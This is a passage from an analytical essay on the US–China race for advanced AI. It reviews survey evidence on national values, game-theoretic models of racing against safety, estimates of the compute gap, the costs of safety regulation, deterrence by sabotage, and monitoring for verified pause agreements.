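The difference between the two groups of countries shrinks a great deal once inconsistent answers are removed, so careless answering probably explains some of it. In one table, a quarter of Chinese respondents thought that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal pain, but the table included people who had failed the checks. Without them, the figure was 10%.

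The researchers also recruited British and American respondents through one online platform and the others through a different one. In the American sample, 39% were atheist or agnostic. An American sample from the second platform had about 14%, much closer to the national figure. Translation may also have changed the meaning of the questions. If each of the six countries had supplied an equal share of the usable responses, about 180, the margin of error on a difference between two of them would be around seven percentage points, larger than the gap between China and the United States.

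The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that a worrying minority in both countries will endorse eternal torture on a questionnaire, but poor evidence that this minority is larger in China. It does not show that any of them would inflict it, and the respondents were not the people likely to control a superintelligence. The essay describes the Chinese government as less worrying in one respect, because it lacks the religious fanaticism that might lead to some of the worst futures.

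### How far present governments predict distant futures

Nearly all the evidence for preferring one country describes how it has behaved in the past few decades. Over longer periods, governments change too much for recent behavior to be a good guide. The Chinese Communist Party caused the famine of the Great Leap Forward, and within about twenty years it was adopting reforms that helped end mass poverty. Enslaved people helped build the White House, where a Black president later lived. Before the industrial revolution, few people could vote and states provided hardly any welfare, so an expert then trying to predict the politics of an industrial world would probably have missed both mass democracy and the welfare state.

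Countries also contain very different people. A LessWrong user called robo warned against treating a country as uniform, noting that the company that did most to give away its software was DeepSeek, in China. But robo added that if 100 random Americans wrote a constitution for AI and 100 random Chinese people wrote another, the American one would probably put more weight on self-determination and less on unity. Someone else replied that Google's staff are not random Americans, and DeepSeek's staff are surely not random Chinese people either.

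It is also uncertain how much a government's outlook would shape its AI. An American system might follow the president, the constitution, the managers of the company that built it, or opinions common on the English-language internet. Chinese developers also train on a lot of Western text, and one commenter noticed that their models often express very Western-sounding attitudes. Neither *The Communist Manifesto* nor *The Federalist Papers* were written with superintelligence in mind, so even an AI that followed them faithfully would have to work out how they apply to a world that has it.

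How much we can infer about the long run from today's governments and leaders depends on how soon lock-in happens, because lock-in would stop governments from changing. If it took fifty years, the Communist Party and the American republic might both be unrecognisable, and a preference between them today would matter little. If one person gained permanent control within the next two or three years, who that person was would matter a great deal, perhaps more than which country they came from. A transition that fast would also leave very little time to make sure that humans could control the AI.

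## Whether racing is better than restraint

A government that wants to beat its rival has to decide how much danger to accept, which depends partly on how bad it thinks losing would be. Several models quantify this trade-off. Most of their inputs are guesses, so they can't settle whether the United States should race, but they show which guesses the answer depends on.

### How enmity reduces safety

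*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

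A team values building safe AI itself at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival building safe AI at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, μ is 0.5, and neither team knows how skilled it or its rival is. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/2. Neither team wants to change its safety level once the gain equals the cost:

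ε × s × e / μ = ε / 2, so s = μ / (2e)

When enmity is 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. Halving enmity to 0.5 doubles each team's safety level to 0.5. When enmity is 0.25, both teams take every precaution.

The table gives the chance of disaster for the same two teams when they know more.

| Enmity (e) | Teams know no skill levels | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
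|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

Danger rises with enmity whatever the teams know about skill levels, and at any given level of enmity it is lowest when they know nothing about them. This is partly because a team that knows it is weak has to take large risks to have any chance of winning. When both skill levels are public, the better team cuts its safety just far enough that the weaker one gives up competing. This happens at a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is the better team's lead in skill and e is the level of enmity, so a larger lead makes the winner safer. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the better team takes only a tenth of full precautions.

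Even bitter rivals would gain from an agreement to take full precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), whose model was inspired by *Racing to the Precipice*, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. For two teams it is s × (1 − e/2), where s is the probability of avoiding disaster and e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, where each team considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, the payoff is 0.125 if they race without knowing any skill levels and 0.5 if both take full precautions. The agreement would make each team four times better off, but each could then gain more by secretly cutting corners.

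*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence that falling behind pushes people towards unsafe development. In the experiment, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Participants in an experiment have much less to lose than a government does, which could make them either more reckless or more cautious.

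### An estimate for the United States and China

The pseudonymous writer niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, compared two choices for the United States: racing China to transformative AI, or standing aside while China builds it alone. On niplav's scale extinction is worth 0, and a future in which a consortium builds AI without time pressure is worth 1. The post draws risks and values at random from probability distributions and averages the results. These are the averages of the inputs:

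| Who builds transformative AI | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if the world avoids it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China, after a race | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| China, alone | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.7225 |
| A consortium | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.980 |

The post rates China as riskier mainly because people there discuss AI alignment less. It assumes that without a race China would spend about four more years developing AI and would take more care. It gives the two countries' futures similar values partly because niplav expects every government to do badly at what matters most, settling the universe after a long reflection.

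Racing scored 0.754 and standing aside 0.722, which surprised niplav. The post then supposes that the United States holds back and tries to persuade China to join a consortium. This scores 0.748 if the chance of success is 10%, slightly worse than racing, and 0.774 if it is 20%, which is better. The break-even point is therefore near 13%. The character in the post who favours racing finds 10% believable and 20% too high, so the argument depends on a difference of a few percentage points in a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

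The comparison is even more sensitive to other inputs. In the next table, only the scores in the top row come from niplav's simulation. The other rows and all the break-even odds are new calculations from the post's averages.

| Assumptions | Racing | Standing aside | Consortium odds at which restraint breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| niplav's inputs | 0.754 | 0.722 | 13% |
| The United States wins 90% of races | 0.834 | 0.722 | 43% |
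| Chinese-led futures are worth 0.5 | 0.642 | 0.425 | 39% |
| Only survival counts, and each country wins half of races | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0% |
| Catastrophe risk is 60% with a race and 45% without | 0.352 | 0.468 | Restraint is already better |

The row for a 90% chance of winning matters because niplav's inputs imply that the United States would win only about 53% of races. The post draws the two countries' arrival dates independently, and China's distribution is centred a year later than the American one but spreads over decades. If AI is hard to build, though, it will be hard for both countries, so a one-year lead should win far more often than this. niplav noticed the problem but expected it to matter only slightly. Raising the chance of winning to 90% more than triples the odds of a consortium needed for restraint to be the better choice.

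If only survival counts, racing and standing aside are equally good, because an even mixture of a 90% and an 80% chance of survival averages to 85%. The post's case for racing therefore depends on valuing an American-led future more highly and on America being slightly more likely to win. A person who puts survival first and expects an even race has no reason to prefer racing, and should prefer restraint if there is any chance of a consortium.

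The post also uses lower risk figures than niplav, its author, believes, because niplav wanted to argue from a typical reader's view. Personally, niplav put the risk of catastrophe at about 60%, mostly from worlds with a race, and at 45% without one. With those figures, restraint scores higher than racing, 0.468 to 0.38, even if the United States is certain to win the race.

These scores don't account for the delay that restraint would cause. By the post's estimate, a consortium would take about 20 years longer than an American project in a race. At today's death rate, some 1.2 billion people would die in that time. Anyone who judges AI by what it does for people now alive would subtract a lot from the consortium's score.

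The post also treats racing and seeking a consortium as alternatives, although a country can negotiate while it keeps developing AI. If the United States raced whenever talks failed, a 10% chance of a consortium would raise its score from 0.754 to about 0.777. Even if talks reduced its lead, the attempt would do more good than harm unless its chance of winning a later race fell from 53% to below about 41%. Few governments would consider standing aside without an agreement, so showing that racing is better than that is a weak argument for racing as fast as possible.

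### How large the American lead is

The United States has far more computing power than China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined Huawei's Horinger data centre, one of China's largest for AI, for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that Horinger has as much computing power as about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much, and would still have eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of that range.

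A single site is weak evidence about a whole country, but chip production shows a similar gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei produces about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Memory is one of the main limits. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese companies also use American chips that they stockpiled or smuggled, so the gap between the two countries is smaller in usable computing power than in chip production.

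The gap in finished models is much narrower. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that they may fall up to nine months behind. In March the best American model led by only 2.7% on one set of user ratings, according to a Stanford report quoted by Futurism, and the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025.

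A country with far more chips than its rival can still have only a small lead in models if its chips are spread among many companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put Google's share of the world's advanced computing power at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5–10% and that of the Chinese company DeepSeek at barely 1%. In its scenario, China gathers 10% of the world's total into a single national project, enough to match or exceed OpenAI's share. The American lead therefore depends partly on whether China concentrates its chips, and an American national project could give it a reason to do so.

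So the United States would probably win well over 53% of races if both countries kept their present course, but it might win by only a few months. In niplav's model, whichever country finishes first gets the whole future. If a lead of seven months is too short to produce lasting dominance, winning, and therefore racing, is worth less than the model assumes.

### What safety costs the leader

Scott Alexander estimates the cost of safety rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considers laws such as California's SB 53, which make the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Two non-profits that do such tests spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, and Alexander allows $25 million for a company to do the same work. Training a future model might cost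 perhaps $25–75 billion, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise this to about 1%. He adds another 1% for rules campaigners are likely to ask for next.

If America can train a model ten times the size of China's, rules that impose a 2% cost would reduce that to about 9.8 times. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, the rules would shorten it by three to six days.

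By comparison, he cites projections that allowing Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage from 10–30 times to about 2 times. By the same conversion, a fall from 10 to 2 would remove about 70% of the lead. He also thinks some safety measures would help America stay ahead, because securing a data centre so that an AI can't hack its way out also makes it harder for a spy to hack in, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle.

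These figures suggest that fear of China is a poor reason to reject modest safety rules. They don't apply to stronger measures, such as waiting six months to understand a worrying model, which would delay a company however little the tests cost. The extra year or two of safety work that Amodei wants is longer than most estimates of the American lead.

### The claims a case for racing needs

Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, argues in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025) that advocates of racing usually run four claims together:

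- AI could in principle give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to have that advantage.
- The United States can get it under present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment.
- Trying to get it is the best American policy even after rivals react.

A person can accept any of these claims and reject the next. For example, someone who gives the four claims probabilities of 90%, 70%, 50% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all four are true at about 19%.

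Mateusz mainly doubts that the United States can get a decisive advantage soon. It was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. Modern states have not found a way they consider morally acceptable to contact the people of North Sentinel Island, who have Stone Age technology. The island is a weak comparison, as Mateusz partly concedes, because nobody has had much to gain by trying. The wars are better evidence, but they show the limits of an army that had to limit its own casualties and win over a population. A country with obedient machines might not face those limits.

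If both countries race and neither gets a decisive advantage, they could end up in something like the Cold War, with proxy wars and AI systems close to nuclear weapons. If the United States gets a large but not decisive lead, it will face Gwern's question of what to do with that lead. Mateusz points out that the United States did not attack Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s to stop a rival from catching up.

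The last of the four claims depends on how China would respond. *Against racing to AGI* explains that advocates of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but rejects this view because racing makes the rival more likely to race and adds to dangers both share. Mateusz found no clear sign in early 2025 that the Chinese leadership was seeking world domination through AI, and warned that an American project could create the race it was meant to win. China's later plans for AI agents and domestic chips do not settle the matter, because a country would want both for ordinary economic reasons.

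Mateusz concludes that anyone who finds it plausible that a decisive advantage is out of reach should probably reject racing. That conclusion needs more support, because a policy with a one-in-five chance of success can be worth trying if the prize is large and failure would do little harm. In this case, though, failure could mean a war or an AI that nobody controls. If the US government wants only to stop China from dominating the world, it has to believe that China could do so and would try, but it doesn't have to believe that the United States could.

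### Spending a lead on safety

A country that is ahead can slow down and still finish first. Suppose the United States would win 90% of races at full speed, and could cut its own risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5% by using part of its lead for safety. With niplav's other inputs, racing at full speed scores 0.834. The slower policy scores at least as well if the American chance of winning stays above about 74%. For someone who values a Chinese-led future at 0.5 instead of 0.8, that threshold rises to about 81%. As in the enmity model, a person who dislikes the rival's victory more will give up less speed for safety.

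Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a leader could stop. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. Once the leader halts, there is less and less left to learn, so the follower slows as it approaches. If u is the ratio of borrowed progress to original progress when the leader halts, then

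time to catch up ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

If the follower borrows nothing from the leader, a six-month lead allows a six-month halt. If four-fifths of the follower's progress is borrowed, the same lead allows a halt of about a year. But nobody has measured the borrowed share. Gan inferred it from another group's guess that China would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, so the model explains how a pause could outlast a lead but doesn't show that it would.

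In the same model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and keeps doing safety research, and to 27% if both pause. A joint pause of that length is little better than the leader pausing alone, but a joint pause can last longer. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger from both programmes. If the follower's programme continues until it finishes too, the risk is 79%. Whether the first safe superintelligence could protect everyone from the second therefore affects the risk far more than an extra year of caution. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of the real risk.

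A country also can't use its lead to slow down if its companies are racing each other. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), compares three competing labs with the same three under a common rule. The competing labs put half their computing power into making AI more capable and get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that maximised their joint profits would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. The competing labs move faster because each gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only the third of the added danger that falls on itself. Most of that benefit comes from taking a prize that some lab would win anyway.

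The September accord between the White House and AI companies does not limit speed, so in Gan's model it leaves the incentive to race in place. If every lab raised the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, they would respond to competition by putting 75% into research instead of 50%, and the risk would fall only to about 54%. Gan set the strength of competition to match an assumed racing speed, so the model shows what could explain a fast race but does not test whether labs behave this way.

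The 69-month rule would also be too slow for one country to adopt alone. It leaves 0.06% of computing power for research on capabilities, while in Gan's model of the two countries, a leader must devote at least about 0.86% to be sure of never being overtaken. The United States would need China to slow down too in order to go as slowly as the labs would jointly prefer.

### Deterrence by sabotage

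Rivals might restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", under which states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, for example by hacking its data centres. The idea is based on nuclear deterrence, but a state would have to act before its rival succeeded.

Mateusz doubts that sabotage would work reliably. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, which took years of preparation and detailed intelligence about the target. China has more and better-educated engineers than Iran, and would guard its most important AI project closely. AI agents have become much better at hacking since Mateusz wrote this, but they can also help defenders find weaknesses.

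The history Mateusz uses against racing also weakens the case for deterrence through sabotage. If the United States was unwilling to attack a nuclear-armed rival in the 1950s, China may not believe it would do so now. If the threat is believable, each country has a reason to bury its data centres and hide its progress, which makes a verified agreement harder to reach. Sabotage is probably more useful for backing up an agreement than for replacing one.

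### A verified agreement

Gan also models a joint pause as a game. Each country puts a value of 1 on surviving and a further 4 on controlling the world, and expects half the control if neither gets ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one secretly advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The results for each country are

- both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
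- both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- it advances while the other waits: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- it waits while the other advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. With monitoring, a country that catches its rival cheating in time starts racing again, and the cheater's payoff is 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%. Inspectors could deter cheating without being nearly perfect, although at 32% a country that did cheat would still succeed about two times in three.

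The required 32% chance of catching a cheater depends on how much each country values control. By the same formulas, it would rise to 50% if control were worth 8 instead of 4. If control were worth 2, honest pausing and successful cheating would both be worth 1.6, so neither country would gain by cheating even without inspectors. Gan says no evidence guides the choice of these values. An agreement could therefore depend as much on what each government really thinks it would lose under its rival's leadership as on the quality of the inspections.

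Agreements in this model also get harder to keep. Computing power continues to grow during the pause, so a cheater could catch up faster each month. A follower that would need 12 months to overtake the paused leader at the start would need 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. As this time shrinks, the countries need more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement from the start. If control were worth 8, the agreement would last less than a year.

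Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any of these limits. Such a pause would need cheaper inspections, a cap on the growth of computing power or some other way to lengthen the warning. Shared safety research also helps by making the pause more valuable to both sides. In Gan's example, it adds between six and seven months.

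A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The American advantage in chips may therefore make a pause easier for the United States to accept but harder for China, which would be agreeing to stay behind. Gan assumes that China would have 12 months to respond if the United States cheated, but it might have much less with a larger American advantage.

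The model may also exaggerate the danger of cheating. A country loses in it once its rival overtakes the paused frontier. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits through a 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced stage first, a few months after restarting. Cheating is then decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead while it lasts, for instance in a war.

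Some of the monitoring is already possible. Cottier and Bye could tell from commercial satellite images that fans were turning at Horinger, though their highest estimate of the computing power inside is four times their lowest. Inspectors who could count the chips would do much better, but they might still miss a small site or a discovery that let a country train powerful AI with fewer chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China begin by telling each other where their major data centres are and how capable their unreleased AI systems have become. The two countries could use the channel for AI safety that their presidents agreed to set up in September.

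*Racing to the Precipice* models an AI race in which teams take more risks when they learn how close the race is, so sharing information about progress could be dangerous without an agreement to slow down. How rivals use the information depends on whether they have also agreed how to respond to it. A government that learned its rival was three months behind could treat the news as a reason to hurry or as a sign that it was time for a joint pause.
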